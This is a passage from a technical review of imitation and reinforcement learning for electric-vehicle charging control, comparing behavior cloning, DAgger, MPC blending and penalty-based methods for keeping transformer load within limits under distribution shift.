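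"Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?" proves that the number of training days needed to make a copying error unlikely over a whole day need not grow with the length of the day, provided four conditions hold. The network must be trained with the logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving a high probability to the action of the expert it imitates (here, the optimiser). The same network must make every decision, the expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and the network must be able to represent the expert's rule exactly. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert during training does better in general. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap in performance between the network and the expert did not grow as the tasks got longer.

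A hindsight-optimal expert breaks the last condition, because its actions depend on future arrivals and no causal network can represent such a rule. Given only the network's inputs, the expert's actions look partly random. For experts whose actions are truly random, Foster and colleagues prove that the training data needed can grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can query the expert.

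*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a related case in which the expert's labels are noisy. A learner that only copies a fixed dataset can then need exponentially more data as the task gets longer, but one that can query the expert needs at most polynomially more. This favours methods like DAgger, although it is unclear whether hindsight labels behave like the noise in that analysis.

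All the bounds that count disagreements also work poorly for charging speeds on a continuous scale, though they suit choices such as "start now" or "wait". A network that outputs 1.99 kW instead of 2 kW disagrees with the expert at every step, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is unavoidable, because a learner may almost never match the expert exactly even when its numerical error can be made arbitrarily small.

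There is also a proof that errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous. In some control problems, the error in operation over T steps is at least on the order of 1.05^T times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. Over 96 steps, that factor is about 108. This happens even though the expert is smooth and disturbances die out by themselves. The result holds for any smooth, deterministic network that reacts only to the current state.

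Charging errors probably don't grow exponentially in this way. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its commands. It uses pairs of systems in which the right response for one destabilises the other, and the learner can't tell from the data which one it is controlling. A car battery's energy balance is much simpler. A car that gets 0.05 kWh less now needs 0.05 kWh more later. The shortfall neither grows nor fades by itself, but the time left to deliver it shrinks.

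Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain copying also works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, create this spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording its decisions. The expert then has to correct many small deviations, so the training data include those corrections. On a simulated running robot, copying with enough noise worked about as well as more advanced methods that query the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse, because its poorly trained early networks led it into unhelpful situations.

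A charging engineer could do something similar by holding back energy from randomly chosen cars during the expert's run and solving the problem again after each disturbance. This would take one round of data collection instead of many and would put cars that are behind schedule into the data from the start.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse action chunking, in which the network commits to several actions at once before observing again. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable by themselves. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that robots often did just as well when they chose one action at a time, based on a slightly older observation. Both techniques have a drawback for charging, because a controller that commits to the next hour, or acts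 on hour-old data, can't respond to a car that has just plugged in.

### Charging as a block-placing game

Ghahtarani and colleagues compared plain copying with DAgger on a charging problem. Their expert is an integer program (an optimisation with yes-or-no variables) that schedules charging over a day of 96 quarter-hours, from noon to noon. For each car and time slot, one variable records whether the car is charging and another whether it starts charging in that slot. The program is given all the day's arrivals and minimises the gap between the busiest and quietest slots, subject to the capacity limit and the departure times.

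The network has to schedule the cars one at a time as they arrive. The researchers turned this task into a game similar to Tetris, with one column for each time slot. An arriving car appears at the top as a block whose width is its charging time. The player moves the block left or right and then drops it. The block cannot occupy columns before the car arrives or after it leaves. It drops automatically after as many moves as there are columns.

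The rules permit a placement only if every slot stays within the capacity limit, so a bad decision can make the load uneven but can't push it over the limit. The game is therefore a good test of how errors build up, but not of whether they would overload a transformer. The limit is also a fixed number of cars, unlike a real transformer's headroom.

The network can't move a car once it has placed it, so errors are harder to correct than in the example with 100 cars. If it puts too many cars at 20:00, it can only place the following cars at other times, and some of them may have no good alternative.

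The researchers tested four network designs, one for each combination of two kinds of input and two kinds of output. The input was either a picture of the playing field or a list of numbers giving the block's width and the load in each slot. The output was either a start time or the block's next move: left, right or down. All four designs choose from a fixed set of options, so training doesn't push them towards the average of two good start times.

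Ghahtarani and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using pictures as input and predicting moves. Their bound on the error on new examples grows more slowly with the number of time slots if the input is a picture, and it is tighter when the network chooses among three moves than among 96 start times. However, the bound covers how well a network predicts the expert's labels, not how its errors add up once it is in control.

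In the experiments, the design with pictures and moves did best under both training methods, and DAgger improved all four designs. Part of the picture's advantage may come from showing which columns are closed to the car, since the list of numbers, as the researchers describe it, leaves out the arrival and departure times.

### Plain copying against DAgger

The test cases represent one feeder in Greater Montréal. The researchers estimated that a feeder there serves about 200 home or workplace sessions a day, with 7 kW chargers. Sessions need between 15 minutes and five and a half hours of charging, and most cars leave around 06:00. The four scenarios differ in how many cars arrive and when, and each has 100 randomly generated days.

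| Scenario | Cars | Average arrival time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening peak | 200 | 18:00 | 3 hours |
| Higher demand | 300 | 18:00 | 3 hours |
| Concentrated arrivals | 200 | 18:00 | 1.5 hours |
| Two peaks | 200 | 16:00 for half, 20:00 for half | 45 minutes each |

The main competitors were two threshold rules. Both let cars start charging on arrival until the number charging in that time slot reaches a limit, and then place the others with a simple filling rule. The α rule sets the limit to the average number of cars charging at once on past days. The β rule sets it to the average peak of the hindsight schedules for past days, which is the only number it takes from the expert.

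Plain copying did worse than both threshold rules. Ghahtarani and colleagues attribute this to compounding error, since the network couldn't recover once its early mistakes had led to unfamiliar situations. This explanation fits the improvement under DAgger, which uses the same network design. But DAgger also adds new training days in every round, and the researchers do not report results for a plain copy trained on as many days, so some of the improvement could come from more data.

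The network trained with DAgger did better than both threshold rules, though its lead over the β rule was sometimes small. The 95% confidence intervals of the network and the β rule for the gap between the busiest and quietest slots overlapped in three of the four scenarios. The network's lead was clearer in how far the load deviated from its daily average, where the intervals did not overlap in any scenario or in additional tests with slightly different arrivals.

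The hindsight optimum outperformed every other method in all four scenarios. A causal version of the optimiser, which solved the integer program for each new car without considering future arrivals, did only slightly better than the simplest rules. The network trained with DAgger easily beat the causal version, despite only approximating an optimiser. The network probably learned from the hindsight labels when other cars usually arrive, information the causal optimiser doesn't use.

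In the evening-peak scenario, when every car started charging on arrival, an average of 75 cars were charging at the busiest time, drawing 525 kW. The network trained with DAgger reduced this to 35 cars and 245 kW. If the 200 sessions were spread evenly between noon and 06:00, about 32 cars would be charging at any time. With concentrated arrivals, the network reduced the peak from 116 to 42 cars.

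The researchers value the lower evening peak at up to 32 million Canadian dollars a year across Greater Montréal, based on the grid upgrades that the utility could avoid or postpone. The β rule brings comparable savings, so an operator who only wants a lower peak could get most of the benefit from it. The rule is also easier to inspect and has no neural network that could drift into unfamiliar situations.

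### What DAgger requires

DAgger needs an expert that can produce a schedule in any situation, so a file of old schedules is not enough. Ghahtarani and colleagues started with ten days scheduled by the expert and added ten days run by the network in each round. At every arrival, they kept the network's earlier placements fixed and solved the integer program for the remaining cars. With 200 cars a day, each round requires solving 2,000 optimisation problems, which limits the size of site the expert can handle.

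The method also needs a simulator, because a half-trained network could overload a real transformer. The simulator must be realistic, because the expert can correct only the mistakes that occur in it. If the simulated cars always draw exactly the power they are offered, the network won't learn what to do about a car that draws less.

More queries do not remove the information gap either, because the expert is still given the future arrivals and the network is not. In the earlier two-car example, the network would still start with the average of 5.25 kW after any number of DAgger rounds. When the second car arrives, the two cars need more power than is available, and an expert with a hard capacity limit has no feasible solution. An engineer who uses DAgger with such an expert has to decide in advance how to label these cases, for example by choosing which driver gets less energy.

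### Copying an expert without hindsight

Some studies of battery charging have used DAgger with an MPC as the expert. They concern a single battery with limits on its own voltage and temperature, so they are not evidence about grid limits. *Deep-MPC* (Espin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an expert that knew the battery's internal state and exact parameters. A real controller can measure only voltage, current and surface temperature, so the network again had to copy an expert that had more information. The paper reports that the network met all safety limits in simulation and needed less computation than conventional MPC.

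Pozzi, Incremona and Toti (2025) gave the expert less of an advantage in *Neural Network-Based Imitation Learning for Approximating Stochastic Battery Management Systems*. Their expert, an MPC, doesn't know the battery's exact capacity or resistance and plans for a range of possible values. The network receives the same measured battery state that the expert uses to make decisions, so it can in principle learn the expert's rule.

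Training began with 500 simulated charging runs under the expert, followed by ten DAgger rounds of 100 runs each. The trained network's current differed from the expert's by 0.2 mA on average, with a standard deviation of 100 mA, on a scale of up to 10 A. The network therefore had almost no steady bias, the kind of error that caused the 340 kW peak. It took 0.039 seconds per decision however far ahead the expert planned, while the expert's computing time rose steeply with the length of its plan.

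The evidence that the network respects the limits is weaker. Pozzi and colleagues checked the expert in 100 simulated scenarios, but they show the network's voltage and temperature for only one charging run. The expert operates close to the limits because that is the fastest way to charge, so a copy with small random errors will sometimes slightly exceed them, even if its average error is zero. A charging controller for a transformer has the same problem if its expert uses all of the transformer's spare capacity.

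## What happens when arrivals differ from the training data

DAgger prepares a network for situations that its own decisions lead to, but not for new drivers, a heat pump in every house on the street or a lower transformer limit, unless an engineer adds these to the simulator. Such a difference between the training data and the conditions in use is called distribution shift. Charging sites are prone to it because drivers change their habits when prices, jobs or cars change.

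### What can change at a charging site

Suppose 40 cars are plugged in for the same eight hours and each needs 10 kWh. Together they need 50 kW on average, and the headroom is 60 kW.

| Change | Average power the cars need | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 kW | 60 kW |
| 52 cars instead of 40 | 65 kW | 60 kW |
| 13 kWh per car instead of 10 | 65 kW | 60 kW |
| Six-hour stays instead of eight | 67 kW | 60 kW |
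| Other load rises by 15 kW | 50 kW | 45 kW |
| Transformer limit falls by 15 kW | 50 kW | 45 kW |

After any of these changes, the cars need more power than the headroom allows, so even the hindsight optimum would have to leave some cars undercharged or overload the transformer. An overload after a shift therefore doesn't prove that the network failed, and an engineer has to compute the hindsight optimum for the same days to find out whether it did.

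When arrival times change, a trained controller can overload the transformer even if the site has enough capacity to charge every car. Suppose the same 40 cars arrive and leave two hours earlier, so their stay begins during the evening peak, when headroom is only 40 kW. Two hours at 40 kW and six at 60 kW can deliver 440 kWh, which is more than the 400 kWh the cars need. But a controller that has learned to charge at a steady 50 kW overloads the transformer by 10 kW for the first two hours.

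In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone claiming robustness should state what changed and whether it changed between training and use, during use, or both. They tested three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in small grid worlds and found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part of the task changed, so a good result under one change is weak evidence about another. Their categories are broad for charging, since new arrival times, energy needs and household loads would mostly fall into the same one.

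### Two real shifts at Caltech

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has a garage with 54 chargers and publishes records of its charging sessions as ACN-Data. Li and Sun (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution-Aware Electric Vehicle Charging*, use these records to show how quickly conditions can change. In November 2018, Caltech replaced free charging with a fee of $0.12 per kWh, and the number of sessions fell. Their records start in September 2018, so a network trained before the fee would have had about two months of data, all from when charging was free.

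The pandemic then cut both the number of sessions and the energy delivered. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that both had been recovering since January 2021, but that arrivals were spread more evenly over the day than before the pandemic, when many drivers arrived at about the same time.

Both shifts probably reduced the load on the transformer, because fewer cars and more scattered arrivals need less power at any one time. The opposite change is more dangerous. A network trained on the quiet months of 2020 and still in use when people return to the office would have to handle more cars than at any time in its training data, arriving closer together.

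Caltech has controlled its chargers with MPC since 2018. Drivers enter their departure time and energy need in an app, and the optimiser plans with those values, which are often far from the actual ones. Li and Sun suggest that some drivers may be gaming the system, while others ignore the app or make mistakes. Even so, they say earlier evaluations at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that MPC came close to the hindsight optimum and did better than Round-Robin, Earliest Deadline First and Least Laxity First.

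This MPC doesn't learn from past sessions, so it has no training data that could become outdated when arrival times change. A change in how honestly or carefully drivers fill in the app can still affect it.

### A policy trained before the pandemic

Li and colleagues trained a controller by reinforcement learning on Caltech sessions from May to August 2019, then tested it on three later periods. They also tested a blend of this controller with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller calculated from a simple model of the system. The blended command is

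λ × learned command + (1 − λ) × LQR command

The weight λ starts at 1 and can only fall. How far it falls depends on how well the learned commands fit the system's past behaviour. The table shows average total reward, where higher is better.

| Test period | Learned controller alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 |
| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 |

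The learned controller's reward halved in early 2020, but this is weak evidence that it was performing worse, because the reward grows with the energy delivered and there were fewer cars to charge. In 2021 its reward was only 4% below the 2019 figure. Comparing it with the blend is more informative, because both ran on the same sessions. In 2019 the blend earned 7% less than the learned controller, and in 2021 it earned 27% more. The learned controller had therefore become a poor choice for the new arrivals, but an operator who watched only its reward would have missed this.

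The test simulated five chargers on a line with a limit of 6.6 kW. The simulator corrected any commands that exceeded the limit, and Li and colleagues report only the reward, so the test does not show whether the shift would have caused overloads.

Mixing two controllers in fixed proportions can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose two quantities, x and y, should both return to zero. Under controller A, the next x is 4y and the next y is 0. Under controller B, the next y is 4x and the next x is 0. Either controller brings both quantities to zero within two steps. With an equal mix of the two, the next x is 2y and the next y is 2x, so the two values swap and double at every step.

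Letting λ fall over time avoids this if the system is close enough to the simple model. Li and colleagues point out that their charging problem may violate one of the proof's assumptions, so the charging results are experimental evidence only. But because λ can only fall, a learned controller that loses influence during a morning of unusual arrivals cannot regain it in the afternoon.

### Keeping the network close to MPC

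Li and Sun replaced the LQR with the kind of MPC used at Caltech. In their method, OOD-Charging, both the MPC and a network trained by reinforcement learning propose a command at every step. The method then picks the command closest to the network's proposal that lies within a radius R of the MPC's:

R = max(0, distance between the two proposals − β × sum of prediction errors so far)

At each step, the network estimates what the rest of the day will cost. The prediction error is the cost of the latest step plus the new estimate, minus the previous estimate. If the previous estimate was 50, the step cost 3 and the new estimate is 49, the error is 2. On days that resemble the training data, a well-trained network's errors should stay close to zero. The factor β sets how quickly errors shrink the radius.

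Suppose the network proposes 9 kW for a car and the MPC proposes 4 kW, so the distance is 5. With β = 1 and no errors so far, R is 5 and the car gets 9 kW. Once the errors add up to 2, R is 3 and the car gets 7 kW. When they add up to 5 or more, the MPC is in full control. The errors are summed with their signs, so steps that cost less than expected lower the total and can restore the network's influence later in the day.

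The guarantee covers the expected cost of the day. If the network's cost estimates are exact, the expected cost is close to the best possible. However wrong the estimates are, the ratio of the expected cost to the best possible stays close to the bound for MPC alone. In both cases, the allowed gap includes a term that grows with the size of the disturbances, which are the energy needs of arriving cars and the solar power. The guarantee is therefore weakest at sites with large, sudden changes. The theorem proves only that a suitable β exists, so an engineer has to find it by trial.

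Li and Sun tried five values. They trained the network for 800 simulated days on sessions from 1 May 2019, then switched to sessions from 1 July 2021 for another 400. The table gives the average reward, in thousands, over the last 200 days of each period. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| β | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (network alone) | −2.380 | −3.780 |
| 0.1 | −1.813 | −2.386 |
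| 1 | −1.827 | −2.320 |
| 10 | −2.155 | −2.192 |
| Infinite (MPC alone) | −2.153 | −2.153 |

With β = 1, the combination cost 15% less than MPC before the change and 8% more afterwards. The network alone cost 76% more than MPC after the change, so the combination avoided most of that extra cost, but plain MPC was the best choice for the new conditions. The combination's results also varied much less than the network's after the change, with a standard deviation of 419 instead of 1,771.

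These numbers come from a test with only two chargers and one real day of sessions for each period. Solar power also dropped from a sunny-day level to an average of zero at the same moment, so the pandemic's effect can't be separated from the weather's. The network also kept learning after the change, unlike one that an operator installs and leaves alone.

Li and Sun don't report overloads either, and their radius does not guarantee that the total load stays within the limit. Suppose headroom is 40 kW, the MPC's commands add up to 38 kW and the network's add up to 60 kW. Commands halfway between the two add up to 49 kW, which is 9 kW too much. Any blend of the two proposals stays within the headroom if both proposals do, but the network's can't be relied on to do so in unfamiliar conditions.

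### Small changes for a copied controller

The two Caltech studies are several years old and tested reinforcement learning on a few chargers. Newer work covers many more cars and includes controllers trained by imitation. Ghahtarani and colleagues trained their block-placing networks only on the evening-peak scenario, then changed the average arrival time, the spread of arrivals and the number of cars on the test days by up to 10% in either direction. They made these changes first separately and then together, with 100 days for each test.

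In all four tests, the network trained with DAgger still kept the load closer to the daily average than any of the simple rules did. Its gap in load between the busiest and quietest slots was often about the same as that of the β rule, the better of the two threshold rules. The network trained without DAgger did badly, as it had on days that resembled the training data.

A change of 10% is small here. It shifts the average arrival time by at most 36 minutes and keeps the number of cars between 180 and 220. The tests did not change the capacity limit or the distributions of departure times and charging needs. As in the main experiments, the game's rules made overloads impossible, so these tests measured only how even the load was.

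The same researchers' main results cover four quite different arrival patterns, one with 300 cars. They describe these as evidence that the method generalises, but do not say whether they trained a new network for each pattern. If they did, the results show that the training method works for several kinds of site, but not that a trained controller can cope when its own site changes that much. Showing that would require testing a single network on all four patterns.

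### Larger changes and more chargers

In *GNN-DT*, Orfanoudakis, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested larger changes on an earlier version of their sequence model, which learns to reproduce the actions in stored schedules. These schedules came from random commands, Round-Robin or a hindsight optimiser. The researchers call the method offline reinforcement learning because the model also receives a target for the remaining reward, but training minimises the same squared error that Pilát used.

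The model represents cars, chargers and transformers as nodes in a graph and applies the same calculation to every node, so the number of cars can change without any change to the model. Most simpler neural networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so an operator who adds chargers has to retrain the network.

Orfanoudakis and colleagues trained the graph model on a site with 25 chargers and ran it on sites with 5, 50, 75 and 100 chargers. Its reward got worse as the sites grew but stayed better than Round-Robin's. They also tested it under small, medium and extreme changes to what they call the state transition probabilities, which could cover arrivals, energy needs or power limits. The model kept most of its performance, while two similar models without the graph lost a lot of theirs.

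They report these tests only as average reward, which combines three things. The reward counts the cost of electricity, subtracts 100 points for every kW above the operator's power limit in each step, and subtracts points when a car leaves with more or less energy than its driver asked for. The results for familiar conditions show why this single number is a poor guide to overload:

| Controller | Reward | Total excess over the power limit |
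|---|---|---|
| Hindsight optimum | −2,000 | 2.0 kW |
| Graph model | −2,700 | 21.7 kW |
| Round-Robin | −67,900 | 10.5 kW |
| Full speed on arrival | −197,400 | 1,289.2 kW |

The graph model earned a much better reward than Round-Robin but exceeded the power limit by twice as much. At a penalty of 100 points per kW, exceeding the limit accounts for only about 1,050 of the 67,900 points Round-Robin lost. Most of the rest must come from charging cars beyond the level their drivers requested, which Orfanoudakis and colleagues also saw in an example. Drivers are unlikely to object to the extra charge, and it does not harm the transformer unless the charging happens at a busy time. The model's better reward at 100 chargers could therefore hide a larger excess over the limit than Round-Robin's.

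Another of their results may help engineers prepare for unfamiliar conditions. A model trained on 250 optimal and 750 random schedules reached a best reward of −2,000, compared with −9,900 for one trained on 1,000 optimal schedules. Random commands lead to situations that an optimiser avoids, such as cars far behind schedule, so the mixed data included a wider range of situations. This fits the earlier finding that noise in the expert's actions improves imitation. However, the comparison used familiar conditions, so it doesn't show that mixed data would also help when conditions change.

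### More cars or less headroom

*Improving EV Aggregators' Workplace Charging* (Eland, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measures overloads directly. It studies a workplace car park with ten chargers, where cars can also sell energy back to the grid. The main controller uses constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), a form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward while trying to keep a separate penalty below a set level. In the tests with a transformer limit, the penalty rises when the transformer exceeds that limit or a car leaves undercharged.

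Eland first changed the number of cars. On the training site, the cars took about 100 kWh a day when they charged at full speed on arrival. In the tests, this fell to 31 kWh or rose to 135 kWh. The controller performed well at both levels. At the busiest level, it lost an average of €6.50 a day, the same as the hindsight optimum, while charging at full speed lost €9.10. At least one driver left with a battery below 70% on about 10% of days, slightly less often than under the training conditions.

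But the transformer in these tests was large enough that no controller could overload it. The result shows that the controller can handle an unfamiliar number of cars when the only risks are extra cost and inconvenience to drivers.

For the other tests, Eland used a transformer with a 90 kW limit. During training, the site's other load had an average peak of 45 kW, half of the limit. He then raised the average peak to 60% and 70% of the limit without retraining. The table shows the share of days with an overload. SAC-L is another reinforcement-learning method that adds an adjustable penalty for breaking constraints.

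| Average peak of other load | Headroom at that peak | CVPO | SAC-L | Full speed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 kW (as in training) | 45 kW | 1.0% | 13.2% | 3.0% |
| 54 kW | 36 kW | 3.2% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 63 kW | 27 kW | 6.8% | 33.4% | 10.0% |

The hindsight optimum never overloaded the transformer, so every overload was avoidable with advance knowledge of the day. CVPO's overload, averaged over all days, rose from 0.08 to 0.68 kWh a day. Most days had no overload, but on the days that did, it was about 10 kWh, equivalent to running the transformer 11% above its limit for an hour.

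CVPO still overloaded the transformer less often than charging at full speed, and Eland sees this as a sign that the behaviour carries over well to higher loads. But a controller that had looked almost safe in training became about seven times as likely to overload the transformer after a change that a few new machines in the building could cause. The exact ratio is uncertain because each percentage comes from only 500 runs, with five trained controllers each tested on 100 simulated days. A rate of 1.0% therefore means five overloads.

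SAC-L caused more overloads than no control at all, probably because it traded more energy with the grid, and cars that sell energy in the morning all have to buy it back later. On an example day, both SAC-L and CVPO discharged cars in the morning and charged them in the afternoon, even though the morning price was negative, so they had to pay to discharge. Eland, who trained the controllers on 2023 prices and tested them on 2024 prices, suggests that they may have learned one routine that works on an average day instead of responding to the price. Such a routine is likely to fail when the average day changes.

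Training under the harsher conditions didn't work. When Eland trained CVPO with other load at 70% of the limit, none of the runs got the penalty below the set level, and at 60% they barely did. He therefore suggests training with a lower load than the site has, and adding a safeguard that cuts charging power whenever the total exceeds the limit.

### Controllers that change each other's conditions

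A controller can also cause a shift by becoming widely used. If one house installs a controller that charges when the neighbourhood's load is low, the effect on that load is negligible, but if every house does, the load each controller measures depends mostly on what the others are doing. Wibowo and colleagues note that research on systems with several learners treats changes in the other learners' behaviour as a separate source of shift.

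Suppose each car's controller reads the total load on the transformer every 15 minutes and compares it with a target of 100 kW. It then changes its own car's power by one fiftieth of the gap. With 50 cars and a load of 80 kW, each car adds 0.4 kW and the load rises to 100 kW. The table shows what happens if the operator connects more cars with the same controller.

| Cars | Start | After 15 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 45 minutes |
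|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| 75 | 80 kW | 110 kW | 95 kW | 102.5 kW |
| 100 | 80 kW | 120 kW | 80 kW | 120 kW |
| 120 | 80 kW | 128 kW | 61 kW | 155 kW |

With 75 cars, the load overshoots and then settles. With 100, it swings between 80 and 120 kW for as long as the cars can follow, and with 120, the swings grow until the chargers reach full power or zero. Each controller behaves exactly as it did with 50 cars, so testing one on its own would not reveal the problem.

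One example is the noon spike on 15 March in Pilát's 2018 simulation, when many controllers responded to the same brief drop in load. It was a single event in a three-week test, and those controllers had trained together, so their training included each other's reactions. The networks in his 2021 study trained without the reactions of other copies, but the load stayed fairly flat when fifty of them ran side by side in the test.

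That test had the same number of cars as the training data. Pilát did not test what happens when the other fifty homes buy cars too, and the networks' relative load inputs would make such a change hard to detect. Suppose household load is 100 kW in the evening and 60 kW during an equally long night. Fifty cars that together draw 40 kW at night make the load perfectly flat. If a hundred cars follow the same schedule, the night load rises to 140 kW, whereas spreading the charging over both periods would keep the load at 120 kW throughout. A network that also receives measurements of the neighbourhood's load might correct some of this, or might overreact as in the table.

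A shared tariff can have the same effect without any measurement of the grid, as with the night-time charging in Denmark. Identical controllers that receive the same price could follow it more closely than drivers do, because drivers sometimes forget to use a timer or decide to wait. Differences in arrival times and energy needs spread the charging out only a little, because most cars are already at home by midnight.

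Engineers can reduce the problem by training and testing with as many copies of the controller as the site will have, and by making each controller's response smaller as the number of cars grows. They can also let only some of the controllers respond at each step. In the example with 100 cars, if a random half respond every 15 minutes, the total response is the same as with 50 cars and the load goes straight to 100 kW. However, each car then waits longer, on average, before it responds to a change.

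## Making the controller learn the grid limit

Pilát's network could not learn a transformer limit, because neither its labels nor its objective contained one. An engineer can add the limit to the expert's optimisation problem, plan with a slightly lower limit as a margin, or penalise the network in training whenever it exceeds the limit. The penalty can have a fixed weight or one that rises with the measured overload, and a model of the grid's physics can help the network learn which commands exceed the limit. In simulations, such training has cut overload more than a thousandfold. But none of these methods checks a command before the chargers carry it out, so the network can still exceed the limit. Most of the evidence on charging comes from reinforcement learning, and the tests of penalties in imitation learning used simulated racing cars.

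### Limits in the expert's schedules

The smallest change is one more constraint in the expert's problem:

B(t) + sum over i of rᵢ(t) ≤ L(t), for every time step t

The solver enforces the transformer's limit, L(t), so none of its labels overload the transformer. But squared error penalises a command that is 1 kW too high as much as one that is 1 kW too low. When the solver uses all the available capacity, a controller that imitates it with small random errors will therefore exceed the limit about half the time.

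A margin allows for such errors. With a margin of 5%, the expert treats a 42 kW transformer as a 39.9 kW one, so the network's total has to be 2.1 kW too high before it causes an overload. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kW, overloads occur in about 2% of the intervals in which the expert uses all the power it is allowed. The margin can reduce charging by up to 17 kWh over an eight-hour night, and it gives little protection against large errors in unfamiliar situations.

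Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, measured how much safe labels help. Their expert, an MPC that drove a simulated racing car, broke the track limits in 31 of 120 test runs. A filter that corrected its unsafe commands reduced this to zero. A network that copied the filtered expert still broke the limits in 24 of 360 runs, compared with 55 of 360 for a copy of the unfiltered one. Safe labels therefore prevented more than half of the network's failures, but not all of them.

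### Penalties in the copying loss

The training loss can also contain the limit directly. For a total charging power a, one version is

loss = ½ (a − label)² + ½ λ × max(0, a − headroom)²

The weight λ sets how much an excess counts compared with a copying error. Suppose an expert that ignores the limit charges at 25 kW while the headroom is 17 kW. The loss is lowest when the excess is 8 / (1 + λ) kW, which is 4 kW for λ = 1, 0.73 kW for λ = 10 and 0.08 kW for λ = 100. No finite weight eliminates the excess, because the squared penalty is almost zero close to the limit, while raising the command still reduces the copying error. Cao and Borrelli prove this for a general class of problems. They also show that a larger weight requires smaller training steps, which slows learning.

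In the racing task, the network trained with a penalty weight of 10 broke the limits in 21% of runs, compared with 15% for plain copying. The best weight tested, 0.1, reduced this to 6%. An earlier racing study, *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025), found that a learned penalty substantially reduced violations, but that training varied a lot because the penalty kept changing.

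Cao and Borrelli's alternative trains for copying and safety in separate steps. After each ordinary copying step, the training program finds the safe command closest to the network's own and moves the network towards it. It repeats this several times, finding the closest safe command again each time. The resulting networks broke the limits in 7 of 720 runs (1%) and were as fast around the track as networks trained only to copy.

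Much of the improvement came from the DAgger data. A network that drives more safely reaches different situations, which changes the data DAgger collects. A plain copy trained only on the data from one such run failed in 13 of 360 runs. The proof behind the method covers only the situations in the training data, and the racing task did not meet the proof's conditions. Cao and Borrelli still consider a filter during operation a sensible fallback.

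The closest safe charging command is easy to find if the headroom is known. But correcting commands one at a time would not help in the earlier two-car example. The network gives car A 5.25 kW in the first hour, well below the 8 kW available, so there is nothing to penalise. The overload comes an hour later, when car B arrives. For the network to learn to avoid it, training has to account for how each command affects the rest of the day.

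### A price on the day's overload

Reinforcement learning does this, because it judges a command by everything that follows. Suppose the controller in the two-car example pays a price λ for each kWh of overload, in addition to Pilát's squared loads. If it gives car A between 5.25 and 6 kW in the first hour, its expected cost is

a² + ½ (14 − a)² + ½ (7 − a)² + ½ λ (6 − a)

This is lowest at a = 5.25 + λ/8. When λ is 6 or more, the controller gives car A the safe 6 kW. A linear penalty on the excess can therefore remove the overload completely, unlike the squared penalty, but λ has to be high enough for the site. If car B comes on only one day in ten, the same mistake causes a smaller expected overload, and λ must reach 86 before the controller chooses 6 kW.

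*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in general. If the weight is too low, the controller may ignore the limit, and if it is too high, the controller becomes overly cautious. Even with a reasonable weight, the controller can hover around the limit and sometimes exceed it.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues avoid choosing the price by hand. They state the charging problem with separate constraints:

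maximise E[ − sum over t of (target(t) − P(t))² ]

subject to: E[overload] ≤ 0 kWh per day

and E[satisfaction] ≥ 0.95

E is the average over days, P(t) is the total charging power, and the target is the power the operator has bought or the most the connected cars can take, whichever is lower. During training, the controller's reward is the tracking term minus the overload and the shortfall in satisfaction, each multiplied by its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier.

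After each batch n of simulated days, the program measures the average overload v(n) in kWh per day and updates its price:

I(n) = I(n − 1) + 2 v(n)

λ(n) = I(n) + 5 v(n)

It keeps both values between 0 and 500. The first line accumulates past overload, and the second adds a quick response to the latest batch. If I starts at 10 and three batches have average overloads of 3, 1 and 0 kWh, the price becomes 31, 23 and then 18. The satisfaction price follows the same rule.

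Because overload cannot be negative, the price never falls. If charging decisions cannot remove all the overload, the price climbs until it reaches the cap. The program therefore excludes overload caused by household load alone. A price that keeps climbing is also a sign that the target may be out of reach.

If a controller met the overload constraint exactly, it would never overload the transformer, because days without an overload cannot offset days with one. In practice, training uses a limited number of simulated days and only brings the average overload close to zero. Even an average of 0.01 kWh a day would allow a 42 kW transformer to run 35% above its limit for a quarter of an hour once a year. The penalty weight on overloads also has no effect after training, since it is not an input to the network and an overload at the real site does not change it.

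### From Round-Robin to a trained controller

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues built a hybrid controller whose network outputs a correction that the program adds to Round-Robin's command for each port. The controller's training memory starts with 100,000 Round-Robin decisions, equivalent to about 1,040 days at one site. The controller then learns by trial and error for a million more steps. The reward, rather than a match with Round-Robin, determines whether a correction was good.

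Training also used a margin, with transformer limits 5% below the real ones and a satisfaction target of 0.98 instead of 0.95. Part of the margin covers charger losses. The simulator counts the power that reaches the batteries, but the transformer has to supply up to 5% more.

The researchers trained five networks for each of two simulated sites and tested them on the same 100 days as Round-Robin. One site is a district with 600 ports and 122 substations, and the other is the 42 kW transformer with 20 chargers.

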